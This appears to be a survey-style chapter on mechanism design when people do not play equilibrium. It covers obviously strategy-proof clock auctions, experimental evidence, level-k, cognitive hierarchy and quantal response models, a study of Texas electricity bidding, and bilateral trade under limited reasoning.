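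A bidder in an ascending clock auction values a painting at $80. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they choose, and the last one left buys at the current price. While the price is below $80, quitting gives her nothing, and staying with a plan to quit at $80 gives her nothing at worst. Once the price passes $80, quitting still gives her nothing, while staying gives her nothing at best and may lose her money. So at every price, the worst result of the right choice is at least as good as the best result of the wrong one.

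In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder who values the painting at $80 might bid $80, lose and earn nothing, whereas a bid of $90 might win the painting for $10 and leave her $70 better off. Truthful bidding therefore fails Li's test. A bid of $80 would also have won the painting for $10, but she has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids to see this. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone could recognise it as dominant without such case-by-case comparisons.

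Players also don't need to trust the parts of an obviously strategy-proof mechanism that they can't check. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) gives the example of an American auction that paid television stations to give up their broadcasting frequencies. Each station received a series of falling offers and could quit at any time and stay on the air. The auctioneer's software had to solve a problem with up to 2.7 million interference constraints, and most stations couldn't check its work. But they could see that they should continue until the offer fell below what staying on the air was worth to them.

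When each person either gets an item or doesn't, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction, though different people may face different prices. *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) corrects this theorem's treatment of one corner case.

### Do people play better with a clock?

In a 1987 experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin, the price equalled the second-highest value in 76% of clock auctions but in at most 20% of sealed-bid second-price auctions. Li's 2017 experiment repeated the comparison with more groups of bidders. In the last five of ten rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $1.77 in clock auctions and $4.99 in sealed-bid auctions. If everyone bid truthfully, the winner would expect a profit of only about $4.

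People might do better with clocks just because they have seen such auctions before. Li therefore also tested unfamiliar versions of both auctions, which added a random amount of up to $3 to the price. People still made smaller errors with the clock.

The result extends beyond auctions. Li's experiment also had people rank four cash prizes, and 36% of these games ended with a different allocation than truthful rankings would have produced. When players took turns picking from the remaining prizes, only 7% did. Li later ran both versions with people playing only once, for prizes twelve times as large, and the figures were 40% and 8%.

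On the scale that Shah and colleagues reconstructed from published results, people's bids deviate from their values by 9.3% in sealed-bid second-price auctions and by 3.5% in clock auctions where they can see how many rivals remain. Both figures are for auctions with correlated private values, and their uncertainty ranges (6.8% to 11.7% and 2.0% to 5.4%) do not overlap. If the clock auction hides the number of remaining rivals, the deviation is 5.8%, but its range of 2.3% to 10.1% overlaps the sealed-bid range, so the advantage over sealed bids is less certain.

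Obvious strategy-proofness may not be the main reason for the improvement. One of the experiments that Shah and colleagues draw on separated the effects of the clock's features. Some bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock carry them out. After the first three rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement over ordinary sealed bids. Letting people bid live, which makes the best choice obvious in Li's sense, added about an eighth, too little to distinguish from chance. The rest came from seeing rivals drop out during live bidding. In the first round, live bidding reduced errors substantially, which matters in markets where people take part only once. But it had no such advantage when the experimenters first introduced the unfamiliar versions.

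### Explaining the rules better

These results suggest that a designer could keep sealed bids but describe the auction differently, for example from a single bidder's point of view. The other bids determine a price that she cannot influence, and she buys the painting if her own bid is above that price. This description makes it easier to see why she should bid her value. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Clayton Thomas proposed such descriptions for a range of mechanisms in 2023.

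The evidence that better descriptions help bidders is weaker than the evidence that clocks do. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment that compared descriptions of the second-price auction. Average errors were 51 to 55 cents, which suggests that the wording made little difference. In the experiment that separated the clock's features, sealed bidders whose instructions mentioned the clock did no better at first than ordinary sealed bidders. They improved only after watching it run.

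A designer can also tell people to be truthful. The American programme that matches medical graduates to hospitals does this prominently. Yet in a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23% of medical students who had recently used the programme submitted untruthful rankings. Participants sometimes have good reason to distrust such advice. Li notes that the programme once told students that truthful ranking was in their interest, which was false under the algorithm it used at the time. Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions.

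### Where obvious strategy-proofness is impossible

Many strategy-proof rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. One is top trading cycles, a method for people who each own a house and may want to swap. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite house, or to themselves if they prefer their own. There is always at least one cycle, in which each person points to the next and the last points to the first. The people in the cycle trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining houses. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy, but Li proves that no procedure can make it obviously dominant when there are three or more people.

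Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each like both of the others' houses better than their own. Someone has to reveal a preference first. Suppose it is Ann, and she likes Ben's house best. If she says so, Ben and Cat may want each other's houses and swap, so she keeps her own. If she claims to like Cat's house best, Cat may want to swap with her, and she gets Cat's house. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. Ben or Cat would face the same problem if they went first.

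Some games that are hard to play also pass Li's test. In a chess position from which White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant because even its worst result is a win, but players often fail to find it. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan have proposed stricter tests that limit how far ahead a player has to plan. Ascending clock auctions pass a version in which players plan only one step ahead.

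### Ruling out equilibria that people would not approach

Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, accept that people will often fail to play dominant strategies and ask whether such mistakes could lead them towards a bad equilibrium. They consider "payoff-monotone" play, in which people choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and actions with equal expected payoffs equally often. An approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium is one that such play can get arbitrarily close to. The definition covers many models of noisy choice, including standard quantal response models, so the designer doesn't have to commit to one model.

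Suppose two people each prefer the other's house. Under top trading cycles, it is an equilibrium for both to insist on keeping their own, because neither can bring about a swap alone. But if there is any chance that one will agree to swap, the other does better by agreeing too. In payoff-monotone play, each therefore agrees at least half the time, so the only equilibrium their behaviour can approach is the one in which they swap.

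Velez and Brown show that this reasoning extends to a large class of rules. They assume that all players derive their beliefs from the same probability distribution over types, called a common prior. A direct mechanism then produces the intended outcome in every approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium, for every common prior, if and only if the social choice function is strategy-proof and non-bossy. Non-bossy means that nobody can change the outcome by misreporting without changing her own payoff. Top trading cycles is non-bossy if nobody is indifferent between houses, because a false report that leaves someone with the same house leaves everyone else's house unchanged.

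The second-price auction is bossy, because a losing bidder can change what the winner pays without changing her own payoff. Suppose two bidders value the item at $3 and $2, both know this, and bids must be $1, $2 or $3. The bidder with the $2 value will almost certainly lose whether she bids $1 or $2, so she has almost no reason to prefer one to the other. In one approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium, she bids each amount half the time, and the seller earns $1.50 on average instead of $2.

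Uncertainty about the rival's value can prevent this. If the second bidder thinks the rival's value might be $1, bidding $1 risks a tie for a painting that bidding $2 would win outright. Velez and Brown prove that the second-price auction always works in their sense when every bidder considers every combination of the others' values possible. The same is true of deferred acceptance, which is also bossy.

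An experiment by James Andreoni and colleagues (2007) supports the same conclusion. Velez and Brown calculate from its data that when bidders in second-price auctions knew only their own values, 68% of bids were truthful and the price equalled the second-highest value in 67% of auctions. When bidders knew everyone's values, these figures fell to 51% and 37%. Losing bidders then often bid more than their own values, apparently out of spite, and average revenue was 7.4% above the second-highest value.

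The theorem still relies on people getting close to equilibrium, so it is more useful for experienced players than for families choosing a school once. It also treats a combination of types as possible even if its probability is one in a million, although such a small chance would hardly affect anyone's behaviour. Velez and Brown do not say how close to equilibrium people must be for the guarantee to matter in such cases.

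### Tolerating faulty players and simplifying beliefs

Kfir Eliaz took a different approach in a 2002 paper on fault-tolerant implementation. In his model, up to a fixed number of faulty players may behave in any way, and neither the designer nor the other players know who they are. The other players' strategies must be best responses whatever the faulty players do.

Suppose eleven engineers all know which of two pumps is broken, and their employer replaces the pump that most of them name. Even if four of them name the wrong pump, the other seven outvote them, and none of the seven could change the result by lying. But it is also an equilibrium for all eleven to name the wrong pump. Eliaz wants every equilibrium to produce the right outcome, so he needs a stronger version of Maskin's monotonicity condition and requires the faulty players to be a minority.

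Tolerating even a few mistakes can make a mechanism much more reliable. The earlier example, which needed all 20 participants to play their equilibrium strategies, worked only about 36% of the time. If it could tolerate mistakes by up to two players, it would work 92% of the time. The improvement may be much smaller when people make mistakes for the same reason, as when many weak applicants to a degree programme all decide not to ask for a scholarship.

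Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li (2019) require less than strategy-proofness. In their "strategically simple" mechanisms, a player may need to estimate what the others want, but never what they believe. Shengwu Li (2024) describes a committee whose members rank all the alternatives while the chair picks two of them for a head-to-head vote. The members should rank truthfully, and the chair has to estimate their preferences but can ignore what they believe about the chair.

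Börgers and Li prove that, under fairly general conditions, all strategically simple mechanisms resemble this one. For any set of preferences, once players discard each action that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse, only one player's choice affects the outcome. In trade between one buyer and one seller, the only such mechanisms are those in which one side may name a price and the other accepts or refuses.

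### Which goals are out of reach?

A seller with one item gives up little by demanding these guarantees. If the bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same well-behaved distribution, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price earns as much in equilibrium as any other mechanism. A clock auction that starts at the reserve price earns the same amount and is obviously strategy-proof. The seller loses more when values are correlated, because the guarantees prevent him from using side payments to capture the bidders' gains. But he could rely on those payments only if he knew the bidders' beliefs very precisely.

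The losses can be larger when there are several items. In some such cases, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism always gives the items to the people who value them most. But Li reports that if the items are substitutes and people's values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves at least half the greatest possible expected value.

For some goals, no strategy-proof mechanism exists, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows for voting. School authorities can make deferred acceptance strategy-proof for students, but for some school priorities, no procedure makes it obviously strategy-proof.

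A designer who relies on guarantees also gives up any gain from predictable mistakes. In groups of five, Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions raised more revenue than their second-price auctions, though the second-price auction has the stronger guarantee. Shengwu Li and Piotr Dworczak argued in 2024 that a designer facing unsophisticated participants may do better with complex rules that confuse them. But the designer has to know which mistakes people will make to profit from their confusion.

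## How can behaviour be predicted without equilibrium?

Since the mid-1990s economists have built behavioural models to predict the mistakes people make in games. Most of these models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead, that they choose noisily, or both. In the models with noisy choice, the more a mistake would reduce a player's payoff, the less often the player makes it.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

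The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so it makes no sense to guess higher than that. But if nobody guesses above 67, two thirds of the average can't be more than 45, so nobody should guess above 45. Repeating the argument lowers the limit towards 0, and in equilibrium everyone guesses 0.

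People guess much higher. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) collects 24 sets of guesses from this game and its variants. In one set, from an experiment Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, 66 German students guessed 37.2 on average. Against them, a guess near 25 would have done well and a guess of 0 badly.

Nagel, and separately Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, explained such results with what economists now call the level-k model. Level-0 players don't think about the others. If they pick numbers at random, they guess 50 on average. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0, so she guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. To forecast a group's guesses, a researcher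 must also estimate how many players are at each level.

Level-k players above level 0 do the best they can given their beliefs, but level-k is not an equilibrium model because those beliefs are wrong. A level-2 player, for example, is sure that all the others are at level 1, even if half of them are at level 2 like her.

Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model gives people somewhat better beliefs. Someone who thinks k steps ahead knows that the others differ, and she knows the relative numbers of players at every lower step. But she overlooks anyone who thinks as far ahead as she does or further. The share of players who think k steps ahead follows a Poisson distribution,

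f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ) / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. This formula makes long chains of reasoning rare, in keeping with the limits of human memory. The table shows the result for the guessing game when τ is 1.5.

| Steps | Share of players | Average she expects from the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
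| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | about 34 | about 23 |

A two-step thinker, for example, expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to guess 33.3, for an average of 40. She guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7. The whole group's average is 33.5.

For Nagel's students, Camerer and colleagues estimate that τ is 1.1, which gives an average guess of 36.9. They chose τ to match the average, so the match doesn't test the model. The spread of the guesses is a better test, and the model predicts a standard deviation of 19.4, close to the actual 20.0. It is less accurate on the most common guess, predicting 34 when the actual one was 25.

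The estimates of τ vary a lot between groups: 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. They fall almost to zero in versions of the game where players must aim above the average instead of below it. The median is 1.3, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for new games.

In the guessing game with only two players, the lower guess always wins, so the model predicts that everyone who thinks at least one step ahead will guess 0. If τ is 1.5, that is 78% of people. In experiments, people guess 0 more often in pairs than in threes, but not nearly as often as the model predicts.

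It does better in some games with several equilibria, where equilibrium theory alone makes no definite prediction. Suppose the members of a group each decide whether to join a project. If everyone joins, each gets $1. If anyone stays out, those who joined get nothing. Staying out always pays 40 cents. Everyone joining is an equilibrium, and so is everyone staying out. In a pair, a one-step thinker gives the other person a 50% chance of joining, so joining is worth 50 cents to her and she joins. In a group of three, she gives a 25% chance that both of the others will join, so she stays out. People who think further ahead make the same choices. With τ at 1.5, the model predicts that 89% of people will join in pairs but only 11% in threes. Experimenters have found that larger groups are more likely to end up in the worse equilibrium.

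### Choosing noisily

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a different way of relaxing the standard assumptions in 1995. In their quantal response models, people may choose any action, but they choose better ones more often. The most common version is the logit formula, in which the probability of choosing action a is

exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)).

Here u(a) is the payoff a player expects from action a, and the sum runs over all actions b she could take. λ measures how sensitive she is to differences in payoff. If λ is 0, she chooses every action with equal probability, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

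The payoff a player expects from each action depends on what she thinks the others will do. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players have correct beliefs about how the others behave, and each responds noisily to the others' noisy behaviour.

In a small version of the guessing game, two players can guess only 0, 50 or 100. The lower guess wins $10, and they split the money if they tie. If λ is 0.2 for payoffs in dollars, each player in the quantal response equilibrium guesses 0 with probability 58%, 50 with probability 25% and 100 with probability 17%. Against such an opponent, a guess of 0 earns $7.10 on average, a guess of 50 earns $2.95 and a guess of 100 earns 85 cents. Putting these payoffs into the formula gives back 58%, 25% and 17%, so each player's beliefs match the other's behaviour.

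Quantal response equilibrium is still an equilibrium concept because it keeps the assumption that beliefs are correct, though it drops the assumption that people always choose their best action. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models instead assume that people choose their best action given beliefs that may be wrong.

The logit formula also implies that people make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. If the prize in the small guessing game were $100 and λ stayed the same, almost everyone would guess 0. This is plausible up to a point, but it makes it risky to apply a λ estimated in an experiment with small prizes to an auction worth millions.

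A quantal cognitive hierarchy combines the two ideas by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead and respond noisily to what they expect.

### How to score a forecast

These models predict probabilities, so researchers usually score them by likelihood, which is the probability a model assigned to what people actually did. Counting how often a model predicts the right action is not enough.

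Suppose ten people choose between A, B and C, and six choose A, three choose B and one chooses C. A forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% gives these ten choices a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.3³ × 0.1, or about 0.000126. Uniform guessing, with one chance in three for each action, gives them a probability of about 0.000017, so the forecast does about 7.4 times better. No forecast could do better, because predicting the exact shares that occurred always gives the highest likelihood. A forecast of 90%, 5% and 5% also makes A the most likely choice, but it gives the ten choices only about a fifth of the probability that uniform guessing does, because it puts far too much probability on A.

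A forecast that gives zero probability to something that happens scores zero. This is a problem for Nash equilibrium, which often rules actions out. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled 142 two-player games with 13,863 choices from ten earlier studies. In 82% of the games, somebody chose an action that had zero probability in every equilibrium. To keep the equilibrium forecasts from scoring zero, they assumed that players sometimes choose at random, and they estimated how often.

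A flexible model can also score well by fitting chance patterns in one set of data. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore divided the games into ten parts, set each model's parameters using nine of them, and scored it on the tenth. They did this for each part in turn and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different divisions. One model with eight parameters ranked fifth on the games used to fit it but only fourteenth on new games.

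### Which models predict best?

Even with random errors added, equilibrium predicted behaviour less accurately than every behavioural model in most of the ten studies. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that, under this model, the players would have to be choosing at random well over half the time.

Models of limited reasoning did better in some studies and models of noisy choice in others, but a combination of the two usually beat both. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a quantal cognitive hierarchy with just two parameters, τ and λ. It gave the players' choices in the test games a probability about 10¹¹⁰ times higher than uniform guessing did, compared with about 10⁹⁰ times higher for the cognitive hierarchy without noise.

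These enormous numbers come from multiplying many small improvements. Each test covered roughly 1,400 choices, so the better model gave a typical choice only about 20% more probability than uniform guessing did, or about 40% instead of 33% in a game with three actions. Such a model is much more useful for predicting how a large group will divide than for predicting what one person will do.

The best value of τ depends on the rest of the model. For the cognitive hierarchy without noise, Wright and Leyton-Brown put τ between 0.70 and 0.76, about half of what Camerer and colleagues had suggested. In that model, all the noise comes from level-0 players, who don't think ahead, so it fits best with many of them. When higher-level players could make mistakes too, τ rose to 1.12, which still put about a third of players at level 0.

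### Learning a model from data

Neural networks can predict behaviour without researchers choosing a theory first. In 2016 Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown built one, GameNet, that learned a complicated level-0 rule from data and could add higher levels. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes GameNet as the state of the art for predicting behaviour in games played once, and compares it with a simpler network that provably can't represent beliefs about the other player. The simpler network predicts far worse by itself, but equally well when combined with higher-level players who respond to its predictions. Good predictions therefore require modelling some strategic reasoning, but the level-0 rule can be simple.

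A neural network can also show how much the simpler theories could be improved. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues had 4,673 Americans each play 20 different two-player games online, with two actions available to each player. Players faced a new opponent every time and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience. The researchers generated 1,208 games by computer and collected choices from both sides of each, 93,460 in total.

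They trained a network to predict these choices directly from the payoffs and used its score to estimate the best achievable score. Their scale sets random guessing at 0% and the network at 100%.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 players with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 players whose noise varies from game to game | 96% |
| The same, with the levels also varying | 97% |

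A simple model that assumes people think one step ahead captures most of what the network can predict. Accounting for how hard each game is captures most of the rest. In harder games, people's choices depend less on which action is better.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for features that make a game hard. The main ones include the number of reasoning steps needed to find the equilibrium, the difficulty of weighing one action against the other, and the inequality between the two players' payoffs. They combined these features into an index and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games that scored as harder on the index, people took longer to choose and were less sure that they had chosen well, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). For a designer, this means complicated rules are likely to produce noisier behaviour than simple ones, even among the same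 people.

These games were very small, and each had an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The network is also only the best predictor the researchers could find, so 97% doesn't mean the model is nearly perfect.

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) tries to cover different kinds of games with a single model, using 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles. It prompts an AI model to act like people with different traits and finds that three traits are enough to match human behaviour closely: risk aversion, trust and strategic sophistication. Limited reasoning is therefore still part of the explanation, but so are preferences that level-k models usually leave out.

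### Electricity companies in Texas

Companies that can earn millions from better bidding have more reason to think hard than people playing for a few cents. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) studies the Texas electricity market, where power companies plan their production a day ahead and an hourly auction then adjusts these plans to actual demand. Each company states how much it would produce at each price, and all of them trade at the price where supply meets demand.

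In most markets, researchers don't know companies' costs and have to infer them from prices by assuming equilibrium. In the Texas electricity auction they could measure costs directly, so they could calculate each company's most profitable bid given its rivals' actual bids. The largest company bid close to this, and it was the only one to gain more than half of what it could have from the auction. Many of the others asked too high a price or offered almost no power.

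Depending on the company, the best bids would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than practically ignoring the auction. The market operator published the total of all bids two days after each auction, and every company but the largest could have earned more just by choosing the best response to the bids from three days before. Yet the companies had hardly improved after a year of hourly auctions, which suggests that experience and high stakes don't guarantee equilibrium, even among professionals.

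The researchers modelled 12 of the companies with a cognitive hierarchy. A level-0 company uses the auction only to meet its existing contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company believes its rivals all do this, so it expects little competition and asks for high prices. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and bid closer to their costs. The model lets a company's likely level depend on its size. The smallest company has about a 50% chance of being at level 0 and a 35% chance of level 1, while the largest are probably at much higher levels. Companies whose traders had studied economics, business or finance also tended to be at higher levels, although the staff information came partly from LinkedIn and is less reliable.

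A two-month breakdown at a nuclear plant provided a test of whether companies bid strategically. The breakdown made it more expensive for rivals to expand production, so a strategic company should have asked for higher prices to supply more. The three largest companies did so. The three smallest did not, though they did respond to changes in their own costs. Hortaçsu and colleagues also estimated the model without data from these two months and then used it to predict profits in that period. It explained 56% of the variation in profits, compared with 25% for a model in which each company bids optimally against its rivals' actual bids.

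Unsophisticated bidding makes electricity more expensive to produce. If the owner of a cheap plant asks too high a price, the plant stands idle and the operator has to use a more expensive one. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the six smallest companies became as sophisticated as the median one. Production costs fell by 7% in hours when the market needed extra power and by 18% in hours when it needed less power than planned. Making the larger companies as sophisticated as the largest reduced costs by less.

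The model also implies that a merger can make a market more efficient even if it doesn't lower any company's costs. If companies play an equilibrium, such a merger normally makes the market less efficient, because it weakens competition. But if a sophisticated company takes over the bidding for an unsophisticated one, it may put cheap plants to better use. In the simulations, merging the smallest company with the largest lowered the market's production costs by 2.6% in hours when the market needed extra power. Merging the median company with the largest raised them by 10%, and merging the two largest raised them by 18%. A regulator who assumed equilibrium might therefore block a merger that would lower production costs.

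These simulations depend on the model being right. In comments that share the study's title, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Pakes (2017) points out that the study had to make detailed assumptions that nobody had tested. The most important is the level-0 rule, since every higher level builds on it. Hortaçsu and colleagues chose the rule partly because the least successful companies bid that way. If level-0 companies had bid their costs instead, the model would have predicted bids on the wrong side of the most profitable ones. Choosing the rule this way is sensible, but it makes the model's good fit to ordinary months weaker evidence than its success during the breakdown.

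### Can these models explain anything at all?

A model that can explain any behaviour is useless for prediction. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that quantal response equilibrium, in its general form, can explain any behaviour. For any game and any pattern of behaviour, some kind of noise makes the pattern an equilibrium.

Suppose, for example, that someone can choose an action worth $5 or one worth $1, and she chooses the $1 action 90% of the time. In the general model, she adds a random error to each payoff before comparing them. If she overestimates the worse action by $5 nine times out of ten and underestimates it by $45 the other time, the $1 action looks better to her 90% of the time, even though her errors average zero, as one would expect of noise.

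The proof doesn't apply to the logit formula, which always makes the better action more likely. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded to an earlier version of the criticism with a broader class of models that still rules out some behaviour. In these models, people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they choose an action more often if its payoff rises. Any experiment where people mostly choose the worse of two actions would be evidence against these models.

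Researchers can also test quantal response without assuming a particular formula if they require the noise to be the same in several games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) does this for a series of games in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The test rejects quantal response equilibrium for the group as a whole, but it does not reject quantal response behaviour for more than half of the individual players. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) develops another test of this type.

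The corresponding worry about level-k is that a researcher can choose whatever level-0 rule fits the data. If someone guesses 22 in the guessing game, we can't tell from the guess alone whether she is a level-2 player who thinks that random guesses average 50 or a level-1 player who expects unthinking people to guess 33.

One reply is to fix the level-0 rule in advance. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) looks for general rules that specify level-0 behaviour in any game from its payoffs alone, so that researchers don't have to invent one for each game. Another is to ask people how they expect others to play. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (2017), Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona had some people play games and others predict how they had played. The predictors often expected a few people to play naively and others to play the best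 response to that, which supports the assumption that people expect a mixture of levels.

Once the level-0 rule is fixed, the model's predictions can be wrong. In the earlier first-price auction with values between 0 and 1, level-0 bidders might bid at random in that range or bid their full values. Either way, a level-1 bidder faces rival bids spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and her best bid is the equilibrium bid, (n − 1)/n times her value. Level-2 bidders respond to level-1 bidders, so they also bid the equilibrium, as do all higher levels. Level-k thinking with either rule therefore can't explain why most bids in Kagel and Levin's smaller first-price auctions were above the equilibrium. A forecaster would have to add something, such as noise or risk aversion.

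## Which results of mechanism design survive if players reason only a few steps ahead?

Most of the central results of mechanism design rely on the assumption that players reach equilibrium, so they may not hold if players reason only a step or two ahead, as in the level-k model. Much of the research on whether they do concerns a market with one buyer and one seller, which is small enough to work out by hand.

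### One buyer and one seller

A seller owns an object that is worth c to him, and the only buyer values it at v. Each knows their own value but not the other's, and both values are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the double auction, the buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an ask, and they trade at the midpoint of the two if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

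A trade creates a gain of v − c. Suppose the two trade whenever v exceeds c by at least g. A difference of x between v and c has probability density 1 − x, so the average gain is the integral of x(1 − x) from g to 1, which is

(1 − g)²(1 + 2g)/6.

If every worthwhile trade took place, g would be 0 and the average gain would be 1/6. The traders therefore realise a share (1 − g)²(1 + 2g) of the possible gains.

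The size of g depends on what the traders expect of each other. Suppose the buyer thinks the ask is equally likely to fall anywhere from L upwards. If she bids b, her chance of trading is proportional to b − L. The asks she can meet average (L + b)/2, so she pays (L + 3b)/4 on average. Her expected payoff is proportional to

(b − L)(v − (L + 3b)/4),

which is highest when b = (2v + L)/3. Similarly, a seller who thinks the bid is equally likely to fall anywhere up to H should ask (2c + H)/3. The bid reaches the ask when v − c is at least (H − L)/2, so this is g.

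In equilibrium, both traders' expectations are correct. The lowest ask comes from a seller with c = 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with v = 1, so H = (2 + L)/3. Solving these equations gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4. The traders therefore trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and they realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84%. The double auction has many equilibria, but theorists usually study this one, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found in 1983.

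Level-1 traders expect random offers between 0 and 1, so L is 0 and H is 1. The buyer bids 2v/3 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/3. They trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, so they realise 50% of the possible gains.

Suppose the designer replaces the auction with a fixed price of 1/2, at which the two trade if both agree. Accepting only profitable trades is a dominant strategy, so the outcome doesn't depend on what either trader expects the other to do. They trade when v is above 1/2 and c is below it, which happens a quarter of the time. The average gain from these trades is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the posted price yields an expected gain of 1/8, or 75% of the possible gains. The designer will therefore choose the double auction if she assumes equilibrium, but the posted price if she expects level-1 traders.

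### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade in equilibrium if both sides take part voluntarily, nobody subsidises them, and their possible values overlap without gaps. Myerson had earlier shown the same problem in an example with two possible values on each side, where two traders had to miss one worthwhile deal in twelve.

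The uniform case shows why the theorem holds. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider truthful mechanisms. If every worthwhile trade took place, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v, the chance that c is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could claim to have value v, trade just as often on the same terms, and gain the extra value each time she traded. For her to report truthfully, a buyer's expected payoff must rise with v at a rate of at least v. A buyer with value v therefore needs an expected payoff of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6 for the same reason. But trade creates only 1/6 in total, so someone else would have to supply the other 1/6.

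If the buyer and seller trade only when v exceeds c by at least g, they trade less often and lying becomes less attractive. Together they need (1 − g)³/3 to stay honest, and trade creates (1 − g)²(1 + 2g)/6. These amounts are equal when g is 1/4. If g is smaller, trade doesn't create enough to keep both sides honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can achieve more in equilibrium than this one does at g = 1/4, which is 84% of the possible gains from trade.

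Level-2 traders can exceed it. They expect to meet level-1 traders, whose asks start at 1/3 and whose bids stop at 2/3. With these values of L and H, they generally trade when v exceeds c by at least 1/6, and realise about 92% of the possible gains. Because each expects the other to demand a lot, each makes a more generous offer than an equilibrium trader would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to traders with correct beliefs.

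### How the revelation principle fails

*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) uses this market to show that the revelation principle fails for level-k players. In the truthful version of the double auction, the traders report their values to a mediator and trade if the reported v exceeds the reported c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c)/3 + 1/6. With equilibrium traders, the outcome is the same as in the double auction.

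A level-1 buyer expects the seller to report a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Honest reports of cost would have the same distribution, so her best response is to report honestly. Level-2 traders expect level-1 traders to be honest, so they are honest too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. The table shows the share of the possible gains that pairs of traders realise under each mechanism.

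| Traders | Double auction | Truthful version | Posted price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 84% | 84% | 75% |
| Both level 1 | 50% | 84% | 75% |
| Both level 2 | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The truthful version corrects traders' beliefs. This helps level-1 traders but harms level-2 traders, whose mistaken beliefs were making them generous.

The proof of the revelation principle has a mediator play everyone's old strategies for them, and it fails when players reason only a few steps ahead. If the mediator copies level-1 traders, it turns reports of v and c into a bid of 2v/3 and an ask of 2c/3 + 1/3. In the original auction, a level-1 buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 1/3 and expects to trade a third of the time. With the mediator, she expects a random report from the seller, which will become an ask between 1/3 and 1. If she reports 0.5, the mediator will bid 1/3 for her, and she expects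 no trade. She does better to report 2/3, which produces a bid of 4/9, the same bid that a level-2 buyer with her value would have made in the original auction.

An equilibrium player's beliefs carry over to the new mechanism, because she expects the same behaviour behind the new messages. A level-1 player expects random messages in any mechanism, so the designer can change her beliefs about the outcome by changing the messages. Suppose the double auction doesn't allow bids above 3/4 or asks below 1/4, and level-1 traders expect random offers within these limits. L is then 1/4 and H is 3/4, as in equilibrium, so the traders realise 84% of the gains instead of 50%. Crawford calculates that these limits are best for level-1 traders, and that a designer facing level-2 traders should set no limits. But Crawford knows of no evidence that people adjust their idea of random play to such limits.

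### When the designer wants honest reports

Some designers require honest reports, for instance to make the mechanism easy for participants to use. Crawford shows that under this requirement, with uniform values, the truthful mechanism from the table is the best one for any mixture of levels above 0. This is partly a coincidence, because it depends on real values having the same distribution as random reports.

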